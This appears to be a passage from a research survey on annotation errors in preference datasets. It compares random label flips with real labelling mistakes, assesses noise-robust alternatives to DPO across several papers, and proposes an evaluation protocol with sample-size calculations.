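Lv and colleagues found that models still improved when up to 40% of the rewards were randomly flipped. Zhu and Kang object that real errors differ from random flips. Random flips happen independently for each answer, so they partly cancel out over the 16 answers that Zhu and Kang's set-up samples per question. When the answer key is wrong, every correct answer to that question goes unrewarded throughout training.

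Zhu and Kang also rechecked the data behind a claim by Shao and colleagues that training on entirely wrong mathematical answers nearly matches training on right ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9% lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When half the answers were wrong, models trained with five newer algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3% lower than one trained on correct data with the basic algorithm, GRPO.

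The test on real errors used Text2SQL, the task of turning an English question into a database query. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. They then trained five open-weight models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items, and tested them on a set whose errors another group had already corrected. Training on the original items instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1%.

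On BIRD, Zhu and Kang tried PGFC, which adjusts the rewards for a known noise rate, and set that rate to 62%. The resulting models remained 5.1 to 16.3% behind those trained on corrected items, and on one model PGFC did significantly worse than plain GRPO. The 62% setting may have been part of the problem. Even when the answer key is wrong, most wrong queries correctly get no reward, because they do not match it either. The share of wrong rewards was therefore probably well below 62%, and PGFC may have corrected too much.

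The BIRD experiment is strong evidence that real annotation errors hurt modern models, but it does not establish that they hurt more than random errors, because Zhu and Kang did not train on the corrected items with 62% of the answers replaced at random.

### What transfers to preference pairs

Errors in preference labels very probably depend on content, as they do in image labels. Crowdworkers confused similar pictures even in the simple task of naming an animal, and there is no reason to expect their errors to depend less on content when they compare two long answers. The image and text results also support the earlier finding that a method can lose its advantage when the errors change, but they are less useful for predicting which methods will lose it. Filters based on loss did badly with web errors and imitated errors, but Co-teaching+, which also relies on low-loss examples, gained a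 lot with human labels on CIFAR-10.

The effect sizes do not transfer to preference learning, because a preference pair has only two possible labels. When 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are randomly wrong, the right label has 60% and each wrong one about 4%, and the right label stays the most common until the noise rate reaches 90%. In preference pairs, a 40% noise rate already splits the labels 60 to 40, and the right label loses its majority at 50%. A pair also has no equivalent of a fly in the ladybug class, since a wrong label always favours the worse response.

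Wei and colleagues' control is easier to apply to preference pairs because they have only two labels. Under the conditions of Nishimori and colleagues' proof, errors that depend only on the class amount to random flips in preference pairs, so the counterpart of the synthetic CIFAR labels is the ordinary random-flip test at the annotators' error rate. Any remaining difference between results with random flips and real errors would come from which pairs the annotators got wrong.

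All of these studies needed someone to decide what the right label was. Zhu and Kang had to resolve only two disagreements over their 600 queries, but some labels in CIFAR-100 were debatable. Pictures of a man holding a flatfish are often officially labeled "flatfish", and workers who wrote "man" count as wrong. Such cases are probably much more common in preference data, where two correct answers may differ only in how much detail they give, so correcting labels by hand would settle fewer of them.

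## What robust methods gain on datasets as released

Papers on robust methods usually report a run with no added flips. Public preference datasets already contain wrong labels, so this run tests how a method copes with natural noise. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its method's lead over DPO in this run as a sign that its loss handles errors in real data. But a method can also lead here because it regularises training better and would win on perfect labels too, or because its style scores better with the judge.

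### Gains at 0, 20 and 40% added flips

Their method, UDPO, assumes a flip rate $\hat\eta$ and fits the flipped labels directly. With $a = \hat\eta/(1-\hat\eta)$ and $m$ the DPO margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{m} + a}{e^{m} + 1}$$

Up to a constant, this is the 1988 Copas loss that did well in Luo and colleagues' simulations. It gives little weight to labels that have a low probability under the model. At $a = 0.4$, a label with a probability of 12% gets a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.88 under DPO.

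Wang and colleagues trained two small models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the model it started from on 1,000 test prompts. The win rates below are in per cent, and each method's lead over DPO is in percentage points.

| Model, dataset | Flips | DPO | Dr.DPO | UDPO | Dr.DPO lead | UDPO lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
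| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 0% | 85.4 | 88.2 | 90.8 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| | 20% | 80.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| | 40% | 69.8 | 81.6 | 85.6 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 0% | 72.2 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| | 20% | 64.6 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| | 40% | 56.1 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 26.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 0% | 75.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| | 20% | 68.2 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 9.5 | 13.0 |
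| | 40% | 58.2 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 0% | 73.9 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| | 20% | 65.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| | 40% | 54.5 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 16.0 | 16.8 |

UDPO's average lead is 9.6 points with no labels flipped, 15.3 with 20% flipped and 17.1 with 40% flipped, so more than half of its lead at 20% and 40% is present without any flips. Dr.DPO's average lead grows from 7.8 to 12.9 and 16.2 points at the same flip rates.

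A rough calculation suggests that natural errors could account for the lead at 0%. It assumes that a share $b$ of the original labels is wrong at random and that the lead is proportional to the total share of wrong labels. Flipping 20% of the labels raises that total from $b$ to $b + 0.2(1-2b)$. UDPO's average lead on HH-RLHF is 6.7 points at 0% and 11.5 at 20%, which gives $b = 18\%$. On TL;DR, leads of 12.4 and 19.2 give $b = 21\%$. Both values agree with the published error estimates for these datasets.

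That agreement may be a coincidence. The same assumption predicts a lead of 26 points on TL;DR at 40% flips, but the actual average is 19. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models with the same loss, and those models' leads give a $b$ of 32% for HH-RLHF and 9% for TL;DR.

The reward models gained much less than the language models. Their average lead over standard reward models was 2.3 points at 0%, 4.4 at 20% and 8.5 at 40%. The labels were the same, so the number of wrong labels cannot explain the difference. Either the difference comes from the evaluation, in which the reward models picked the best of 20 responses from an unchanged model, or much of UDPO's lead at 0% comes from how DPO trains a language model.

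IPO's results support the second possibility on one dataset. IPO does not model wrong labels, yet on TL;DR as released it beat DPO by 14.3 points with Llama and 8.2 with Qwen, close to UDPO's leads. On HH-RLHF it gained 0.2 points with Llama and lost 3.7 with Qwen, so UDPO's lead there needs another explanation. cDPO, which was designed for noisy labels, scored below DPO in all four settings at 0%.

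UDPO's settings also make its lead at 0% hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried $a$ at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to assumed flip rates of 29, 38 and 44%, and recommend 0.8 for general use. They prove that assuming too high a rate is harmless if, without noise, everyone would prefer the same response in each pair. But when readers disagree and more than 56% of them prefer one response, say 70%, the loss at $a = 0.8$ pushes the model toward a 100% preference, whether or not the labels contain mistakes.

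The search slightly favoured the robust methods. UDPO, Dr.DPO, cDPO and rDPO were each tuned over three settings at every flip rate, while DPO ran with one fixed $\beta$. If the settings were chosen on the same 1,000 prompts used for the final scores, picking the best of three would add about a point by chance.

Wang and colleagues also tested margin-dependent flips with Qwen on HH-RLHF. UDPO led by 9.2 points at 20% and 11.6 at 40%, compared with 13.0 and 14.8 with random flips. If annotators err mostly on close calls, random flips overstate the benefit somewhat.

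### PLC-DPO and ROPO on five released datasets

Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO and several baselines on five datasets with the labels unchanged. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B trained with each method beat the same model trained with DPO on the same data, so 50% means no gain. Most figures are averages computed from separate results on seven test sets, but for HH-RLHF the paper gives only an average.

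| Training data | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63.3 | 59.3 | 47.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 56.5 | 53.1 | – |
| HH-Golden | 71.4 | 31.2 | 54.3 |
| Nectar-60k | 48.4 | 26.0 | 47.7 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 50.2 | 48.9 | 49.2 |

HH-Golden has the same prompts as HH-RLHF, but its preferred responses are newer and better, so few of its labels should be wrong. Yet PLC-DPO made its largest gain on this dataset. With Mistral-7B, PLC-DPO beat the DPO model on 99.4% of the HH-RLHF test prompts. A win rate that high suggests that the DPO model had failed on these prompts, and a few wrong labels probably didn't cause that.

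On HH-Golden, the baseline labelled rDPO outperformed PLC-DPO, with 78.9% against 74.3% across three models. Cho and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on separating length from quality for this baseline, so it is probably DPO with a length penalty rather than Chowdhury and colleagues' method. If so, the largest gain in the study came from a method that does nothing about wrong labels. PLC-DPO averages 60.5% over all 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, and 55.6% without HH-Golden.

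On the original HH-RLHF, every method eventually made the model worse, because the starting models already wrote better responses than those in the dataset. PLC-DPO declined later than the others. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the baselines. A method that learns more slowly from poor responses would show this advantage even if every label were correct.

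Flip tests on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean, reveal little about how methods perform on the data as released. On Nectar-60k, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO over three test sets was 50.0% with no flips, 56.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 72.3% with 30% flipped. ROPO's win rates were 25.9%, 56.5% and 69.3%. A developer who looked only at the 30% results would choose ROPO over DPO and get a much worse model from the original data. When most labels are right, many of the high-loss pairs that ROPO drops are probably useful.

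ROPO did far better in Liang and colleagues' own tests, where it led DPO by 16 points on Reddit summaries before any labels were flipped. UDPO, Dr.DPO and IPO also had large leads on the same kind of data.

### Whether PLC-DPO reverses the wrong labels

If PLC-DPO's gains come from correcting errors, it should assign most of its "flip" weight to wrong labels. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, labels that contradicted a reward model's ranking had a higher flip weight than labels that matched it in 78% of comparisons. With 20% random flips added, the average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest.

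PLC-DPO did worse when Cho and colleagues flipped the labels of what they call hard pairs. At a 5% flip rate, the average flip weight was 0.07 for flipped pairs and 0.28 for the others, so the method put more weight on reversing labels that had not been flipped. Flipped pairs had the higher average weight only at a 30% flip rate.

One cause may be that PLC-DPO subtracts the running average margin from each pair's margin. A pair with a below-average margin can therefore count as evidence of a flip even when the model's preference matches the label. If margins were spread symmetrically, about half of the pairs would be below average even with perfect labels. Training such pairs partly in reverse keeps margins from growing, which is a form of regularisation.

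In an ablation on unflipped UltraFeedback, removing the flip option lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, which confirms that the reversal matters but doesn't show why.

Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that rejected the held-out labels, also decided the win rates in the main experiments. Reversing labels that conflict with this model's scores will raise a method's win rate under it, even when the labels were right. When Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO fell from 61.4 to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.9 to 61.3% on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts. Its lead over DPO shrank by roughly half, although Claude judged only 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Results on Vicuna also vary with the random seed. DPO models trained with different seeds averaged a 41.3% win rate against one fixed DPO model, with a standard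 deviation of 7.8 points.

### SelectiveRM

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which trains a reward model on single responses rated good or bad. It assumes that similar responses should have similar labels.

1. A frozen language model turns each response into an embedding.
2. For every label and every prediction, the method computes a matching cost, which is the distance between the two responses' embeddings plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
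3. It finds the cheapest way to match a share $\kappa$ of the labels to predictions and trains only on those matches.

A label that contradicts the labels of similar responses is hard to fit, so the method usually drops it. The best $\kappa$ was roughly one minus the noise rate.

The main results do not measure gains on the datasets as released, because Pan and colleagues flipped labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They left the test labels unchanged. Cleanlab had rated all three datasets nearly clean. SelectiveRM had a lower mean squared error than standard training on HelpSteer (0.063 against 0.083), UltraFeedback (0.107 against 0.120) and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.057 against 0.089). The best baseline, ILDE, reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so the lead over other robust methods is small. The comparison leaves out HH-RLHF and SHP, which Cleanlab rated far noisier and where natural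 errors would matter most.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern. If annotators favour long responses, the resulting wrong labels agree with their neighbours, and the method would keep them.

### Estimating the share of wrong labels with Hölder-DPO

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses a robust loss both to tolerate wrong labels and to find them. Its method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies DPO's weight for each pair by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label and $\gamma$ is a positive setting. A flipped pair's influence then goes to zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong, a property statisticians call redescending.

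Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO lack this property, and they group Dr.DPO with them. That grouping is hard to reconcile with Dr.DPO's weight of $p(1-p)$, which also goes to zero unless the batch-wide rescaling cancels the decline. UDPO's weight goes to zero as well.

To estimate the share of wrong labels, the method multiplies the model's probabilities by a scale factor $\xi$ and fits it too. For one member of this family of losses, the definition gives

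$$\xi = \frac{\text{average of } p^\gamma \text{ over the recorded labels}}{\text{average of } p^\gamma \text{ expected if the labels were clean}}$$

The key assumption is that a correctly trained model gives flipped labels almost no probability, so wrong labels add almost nothing to the numerator. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, $\xi$ is then close to $1-\epsilon$, so $1-\xi$ estimates $\epsilon$. The model's probabilities also rank the pairs, and those with the lowest probabilities are suspected of being mislabeled.

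The assumption suits clear-cut pairs. With $\gamma = 1$, a perfectly trained model and 20% random flips, the formula estimates a flip rate of 19.6% if every pair has a true preference of 99%, 10.6% if every true preference is 80%, and 1.5% if every one is 60%. It therefore misses nearly all errors on close calls. Errors that follow a bias can also distort the estimate, as they distort the results of filters that drop high-loss pairs.

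Fujisawa and colleagues report that they found substantial noise in HH-RLHF using Hölder-DPO, and that removing the flagged pairs significantly improved alignment under several training methods. This is better evidence of harmful labels than a robust method's lead with no added flips, because Hölder-DPO's loss cannot explain the gains of the other methods. It does not prove that the removed labels were wrong, because more consistent labels may help training even if they are no more accurate, as with the swapped labels in HH-RLHF. It would help to compare these gains with those from removing the same number of random pairs, and to have people examine a sample of the flagged ones.

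### Experiments that would separate the explanations

If a robust method leads the baseline at 0% added flips because it handles real annotation errors, its lead should shrink when people correct the labels of the same pairs and both methods are retrained. The closest test is HH-Golden, where the lead grew, but HH-Golden changed the responses as well as the labels.

If a robust method beats DPO because of regularisation, a well-tuned DPO should close most of the gap. Testing this requires giving DPO as many tuning trials as the robust method, covering $\beta$, the learning rate and the stopping point. Cho and colleagues tried 24 settings of PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, and it beat DPO in all of them, so its lead there doesn't depend on a lucky setting, but they kept DPO's own settings fixed.

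A lead that comes from the judge's taste should vary between judges, as PLC-DPO's did. Wang and colleagues had three people judge responses to 100 prompts. The human win rates were 62.6% for DPO and 67.6% for UDPO, close to GPT-5's 62.0% and 71.0%. But the models in this test were trained with 40% flips, and 100 prompts are too few to measure a gap of five to nine points reliably. Repeating the comparison at 0% flips, with more prompts and with responses matched for length, would test directly whether UDPO's lead comes from the judge's taste.

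### Whether gains are larger where labels are worse

If robust methods gain by handling real errors, they should gain most on the datasets with the most errors. The table lists each method's lead over DPO with no added flips. The figures for UDPO, and for Dr.DPO on the first three datasets, are differences between win rates for two models each. Dr.DPO's lead on PKU-SafeRLHF comes from Liu and colleagues' test with Pythia-2.8B. PLC-DPO's figures are its direct win rates against DPO minus 50.

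| Dataset | Estimated share of wrong labels | Dr.DPO | UDPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 15–39% | 2.8, 4.8 | 5.4, 8.0 | 6.5 |
| TL;DR | 20% | 14.6, 9.0 | 14.1, 10.7 | – |
| UltraFeedback | 6–23% | 0.4, 0.2 | 8.9, 4.3 | 13.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | 13.2 | – | – |
| HH-Golden | probably low | – | – | 21.4 |

The gains do not follow the estimated error rates. HH-RLHF has the highest estimates, but Dr.DPO and UDPO both gained more on TL;DR, and PLC-DPO gained more on UltraFeedback and HH-Golden. Dr.DPO also gained a lot on PKU-SafeRLHF, the cleanest dataset by Cleanlab's estimate. The main results that fit the prediction are that PLC-DPO did not gain on Nectar-60k or ORPO-mix-40k, and that Dr.DPO gained almost nothing on UltraFeedback.

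This comparison is too rough to rule out the robustness explanation. The error estimates are unreliable, and the HH-RLHF range covers the whole dataset, while UDPO's tests used only the helpfulness part. The models, judges and training settings also differ. For example, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate five times lower for UltraFeedback than for the other two datasets. This may have made DPO overfit less, leaving less for the robust methods to improve.

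## Evaluation designs closer to real errors

To find out why a robust method outperforms others on a released dataset, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. They know this when they flip labels at random, but random flips are unrealistic errors. Other designs use errors more like those of annotators and AI judges while still letting researchers know, at least in part, which labels are wrong.

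### Simulated annotators checked against people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of AI annotators to stand in for crowdworkers, so that researchers could develop methods on cheap simulated labels and then retrain the best ones on human labels.

1. Write 13 annotators as different prompts for GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts vary in format and in the examples they contain. One asks for a preference for long responses and another for short ones.
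2. Label each pair with annotators from this pool, showing the two responses in random order.
3. Flip 25% of the labels at random, to imitate people's inconsistency.
4. Train each method on these labels and, separately, on human labels for the same 10,000 instructions, then compare the two rankings.

The second step introduces errors that depend on content, and the third step adds random ones. Before the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, about the same rate as a fourth person (66%).

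The flips reproduced a pattern that appears with human labels. When a method searches harder for responses that the reward model scores highly, its win rate rises and then falls, because the method starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The win rate did not fall with labels from the 13 annotators without flips. It also did not fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were very consistent and agreed with people at least as often as the flipped labels did. With the GPT-4 labels, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, but with human labels PPO was ahead.

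This is evidence for random flips, but Dubois and colleagues chose the flip rate to get this result. They tried 0, 17.5, 25 and 35% and kept the lowest rate that made win rates fall. At 25%, the simulated annotators were less consistent than people. A single simulated label differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels.

The next table gives percentage win rates against Davinci003. The simulated column uses simulated labels and judges, and the human column uses human ones.

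| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n responses) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.94. Dubois and colleagues report 0.98, but that figure also covers models they did not train, such as GPT-4. Two of the six methods in the table use no preference labels, so only the other four test whether simulated labels can replace human ones. Those four rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. None of them was designed for noisy labels, and DPO was not run with human labels, so it is unclear whether the simulator ranks robust methods correctly.

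Hyperparameter settings transferred less well between simulated and human labels than method rankings did. The best strength for the penalty that keeps PPO close to its starting model was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. The best assumed noise rate for a robust method could depend just as much on the source of the labels.

Simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000 in 2023, compared with $300 for human labels. Their main weakness is that the simulated annotators have biases of their own. They preferred longer responses about as often as people did (64% compared with 62%), but they also favoured the first response shown and responses written by their own model. Randomising the order of responses removes the bias toward the first response on average, but not the bias toward their own model.

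### Simulated labellers with a known bias

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) expresses the bias as an explicit formula. It uses HelpSteer2, in which people scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated labeller prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of these four scores, using fixed weights. The expert, "Alice", has weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. The non-expert, "Bob", has five versions, one of which has weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3.

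Suppose that in the Berlin pair, response B scores three points lower than A on correctness, the same on coherence, one point higher on complexity and two points higher on verbosity. Alice's total for B is lower by $3.12 - 0.47 + 0.66 = 3.31$, so she prefers A. Bob's total for B is higher by $-3.3 + 3.1 + 6 = 5.8$, so he prefers B. This version of Bob makes the same mistake whenever the wordier response is moderately less correct. Across the five versions, Bob's labels matched Alice's on 73% of 8,218 pairs, a noise rate of 27%.

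A researcher could test a robust method by training it once on Bob's labels and once on Alice's labels with 27% flipped at random, then scoring both models on Alice's labels for new pairs. Min and colleagues did not run this comparison. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training pair raises or lowers a model's loss on a small trusted set, to bring Bob's weights closer to Alice's.

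In a second experiment, Min and colleagues changed 6.56% of 15,000 HH-RLHF labels so that the longer response won. Influence scores ranked a changed pair above an unchanged one 80% of the time. Scores based on the reward model's confidence in each label, which high-loss filters rely on, did so only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But the trusted set used for the influence scores contained only pairs whose shorter response had won, so Min and colleagues had to know what to look for. A trusted set from another dataset lowered the influence scores' figure to 62%.

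People also checked some of HH-RLHF's original labels. Among the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence scores, 47 labels were wrong, 38 were right and 15 pairs were ties. Among 100 random pairs, 13 labels were wrong, which is a rare human estimate of the dataset's noise rate. The random sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 21%, which fits Gemini's 15 to 20% much better than Cleanlab's 39%.

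Biased labellers of this kind take little effort to create where attribute scores already exist, but their errors are more regular than those of real annotators. Bob applies his weights consistently and uses the same correctness scores as Alice, so he gives mistakes too little weight but never overlooks one. A hurried annotator who missed the wrong year in response B would score its correctness too high. Min and colleagues also chose Bob's weights to give 70 to 80% agreement with Alice, rather than fitting them to a real annotator.

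### Two sets of labels for the same pairs

A researcher can have an AI judge relabel pairs that already have human labels, rather than invent errors. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* with 155,577 single-turn pairs from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human vote on 68.12% of them, so the two sets of labels differ on about 49,600 pairs.

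They used the labels to test a method that learns a weight for each training example from its effect on a small trusted set. Without weights, reward models trained on 45,000 human votes did better than models trained on 110,000 Gemini labels, and adding the Gemini labels to the votes did not help. With learned weights, models trained on both did best. However, the test labels were also Arena votes, which favours models trained on votes.

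A researcher could use the same data to test robust methods by training each method twice on the same pairs, once with Gemini's labels and once with the human votes after flipping 32% of them at random. Pham and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind with image labels. Driss and colleagues did not train on flipped votes.

The plan is flawed because the human votes contain errors too. If the votes and Gemini's labels were each wrong on 20% of pairs, independently, they would disagree on 32%, close to the observed figure. Flipping a random 32% of the votes would then leave 39% of them wrong, nearly twice Gemini's error rate, so random flips would look more harmful just because more labels were wrong.

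Pham and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. They randomly flipped 20% of their human labels to match the rate at which a judge disagreed with people. If 10% of the human labels were already wrong, about 26% were wrong after flipping, compared with 12.5% of the judge's. This may partly explain why plain DPO did better with the judge's labels than with random flips.

Driss and colleagues also had 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, so they had real bad labels and knew which ones they were. They trained reward models on mixtures of ordinary and flagged votes. The flagged votes could harm ordinary training when they made up a large share of the data, and learned weights restored performance in almost every mixture. Researchers could test robust methods on the same mixtures, although a bot's errors may differ greatly from a tired annotator's.

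Driss and colleagues' audit of response lengths is easy to repeat. In the full set of votes, the shorter response won 40.3% of the time. They also used TracIn, a method that scores training examples by their estimated effect on a trusted set. Among the tenth of pairs that TracIn scored as most useful, the shorter response won 80.6% of the time. A reward model trained on those pairs had a test loss of 1.74, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Driss and colleagues caution that they did not show that the length imbalance caused the high loss. Even so, counting how often the shorter response wins among the pairs a robust method keeps would show whether the method adds a length bias.

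### Several labels for each pair

When several people judge the same pair, researchers can use the majority judgment as a reference label and see where people disagree. Public data of this kind is limited. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed data in which at least two annotators had evaluated every response, and used four datasets. One has three to five skilled annotators per pair. Another has only one annotator for most comparisons and more for a small subset. A third has no human votes, so the paper used reward models as voters.

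Other researchers collected repeated labels to check their own data. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data with AI labels, had people judge a sample of the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares a set of human-verified labels with new labels from people working without AI tools and from AI models working alone. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, ten participants judged the same comparisons twice, three days apart.

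| Source | Size | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 720 pairs | two annotators on each pair | 59% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 720 pairs | the same annotator in two task formats | 60% |
| *TaP* | 300 pairs | one person with another | nearly 80% |
| *TaP* | 300 pairs | one AI judge with another | over 90% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | human-verified subset | new human labels with verified labels | 76–81% |
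| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | human-verified subset | AI labels with verified labels | 63–75% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 75 pairs | the same person three days later | 68% |

The figures are not directly comparable, because some studies let annotators choose a tie and others may not have. The sets of known size are too small to train a language model on but large enough to audit a larger dataset. Three human labels on each of 10,000 pairs would cost about $9,000 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid, and expert labels would cost much more.

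A majority vote keeps any bias that most annotators share, as in the earlier length example. AI judges may agree so often partly because they make the same mistakes.

### A combined protocol

These designs can be combined into one test that changes only the labels and holds the pairs fixed.

1. Take about 10,000 pairs that already have labels from the source under study, such as crowdworkers or an AI judge. These are the natural labels.
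2. Give every pair a reference label. Three qualified people judge it with tools for checking facts, and an expert settles disagreements. The expert marks a pair as contested if neither response is clearly better.
3. Record whether the better response is longer or shorter, and whether the pair is a clear case or a close call. Differences between ratings are a poor guide to closeness. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* notes that annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores, and proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger.
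4. Count how often the natural labels contradict the reference labels, overall and for each kind of pair.
5. Make two synthetic label sets from the reference labels. In the first, flip labels at random at the overall rate. In the second, flip them at the rate measured for each kind of pair.
6. Train DPO and each robust method on all four label sets with several random seeds. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, and tune on held-out pairs with the same kind of labels as the training data.
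7. Score the models on new pairs with reference labels, and measure win rates with a judge that had no part in the labelling.

The second synthetic set follows the logic of Wei and colleagues' CIFAR control, but uses types of pair instead of image classes. Unlike the length flips used to test GAPO, it bases both the rate and the direction of its flips on measured errors.

The outcome is the share of a method's gain that survives when real errors replace random ones. Let $G$ be the method's lead over DPO on a given label set. The share is

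$$S = \frac{G_{\text{natural}} - G_{\text{reference}}}{G_{\text{random}} - G_{\text{reference}}}$$

Subtracting the lead on reference labels removes gains unrelated to wrong labels, such as those from better regularisation. Suppose a method leads DPO by 2 points with reference labels, 8 with random flips, 5 with natural labels and 6 with the matched flips. Then $S$ is $(5-2)/(8-2)$, or 50%, so the random-flip test overstated the benefit by a factor of two. A value near 100% would support the random-flip test, and a negative value would mean that natural errors reduced the method's lead.

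Replacing the natural labels with the matched flips gives $4/6$, or 67%. In this example, margin and length explain two thirds of the gap between random and natural errors (2 of the 3 points), and the remaining third must come from something else, such as tone. If the matched flips gave nearly the same share as the natural labels on several datasets, researchers could use them as an inexpensive substitute for natural labels.

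The share is sensitive to sampling error. On 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of 1.6 points. The numerator and denominator each combine four win rates, so each has an error of about 3 points if the win rates are independent, which is too large when the denominator is 6 points. With 10,000 prompts, the error in each falls to about 1 point. If that is still too large, reporting the four leads is safer than reporting the share.

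The training needs only modest compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 pairs took under three hours on four of the eight GPUs in AlpacaFarm's machine. Testing five methods on four label sets with three seeds each would take 60 runs, or less than 720 GPU-hours on that hardware. Trying six settings for each method on each label set would add 120 runs.

### How many pairs to check

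Reference labels are the expensive part. A cheaper version uses a strong AI judge to give every pair a reference label and has people check a random sample. The sample size for estimating an error rate $p$ to within $h$ with 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

For an error rate of 20% and a margin of 2.5 points, $n$ is 983, so about 1,000 checked pairs are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of 1 point takes about 6,100.

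The rates for each kind of pair are less precise. The table shows a hypothetical audit of 1,000 pairs with 200 wrong labels.

| Kind of pair | Pairs checked | Wrong labels | Error rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case, better response longer | 400 | 20 | 5% | ±2 |
| Clear case, better response shorter | 200 | 50 | 25% | ±6 |
| Close call, better response longer | 250 | 50 | 20% | ±5 |
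| Close call, better response shorter | 150 | 80 | 53% | ±8 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | ±2.5 |

The last kind of pair matters most because its error rate may be above one half, but the range consistent with this audit is 45 to 61%. If the true rate is 53%, showing that it is above one half would take about 860 pairs of that kind, or about 5,700 pairs drawn at random. Researchers could audit fewer pairs by oversampling those with a large difference in length, provided they reweight the results when they estimate the overall error rate.

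### When the reference label is itself disputed

One objection to all of these designs is that people also disagree about the reference labels. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same response on only 68% of the pairs they judged twice. They repeated their choice on 73.9% of pairs where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, though with 75 pairs that difference could be due to chance. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, annotators who judged the same pair in two formats chose opposite responses 12% of the time, and often called a pair a tie in only one format. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, new human labels contradicted roughly a fifth to a quarter of the verified labels.

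Independent mistakes in the reference labels do not ruin the comparison, because researchers can correct for them. Suppose that 20% of the natural labels and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. The two sets disagree on 23% of pairs, and flipping the reference labels at that rate leaves almost 26% wrong. The method's gain under random flips would then be too large and $S$ too small, which would exaggerate the case against random flips. If $\varepsilon$ is the natural error rate and $b$ the reference error rate, the flip rate that gives both sets the same number of wrong labels is

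$$a = \frac{\varepsilon - b}{1 - 2b}$$

which is 16.7% here. The audit has to check both sets of labels to supply the two rates.

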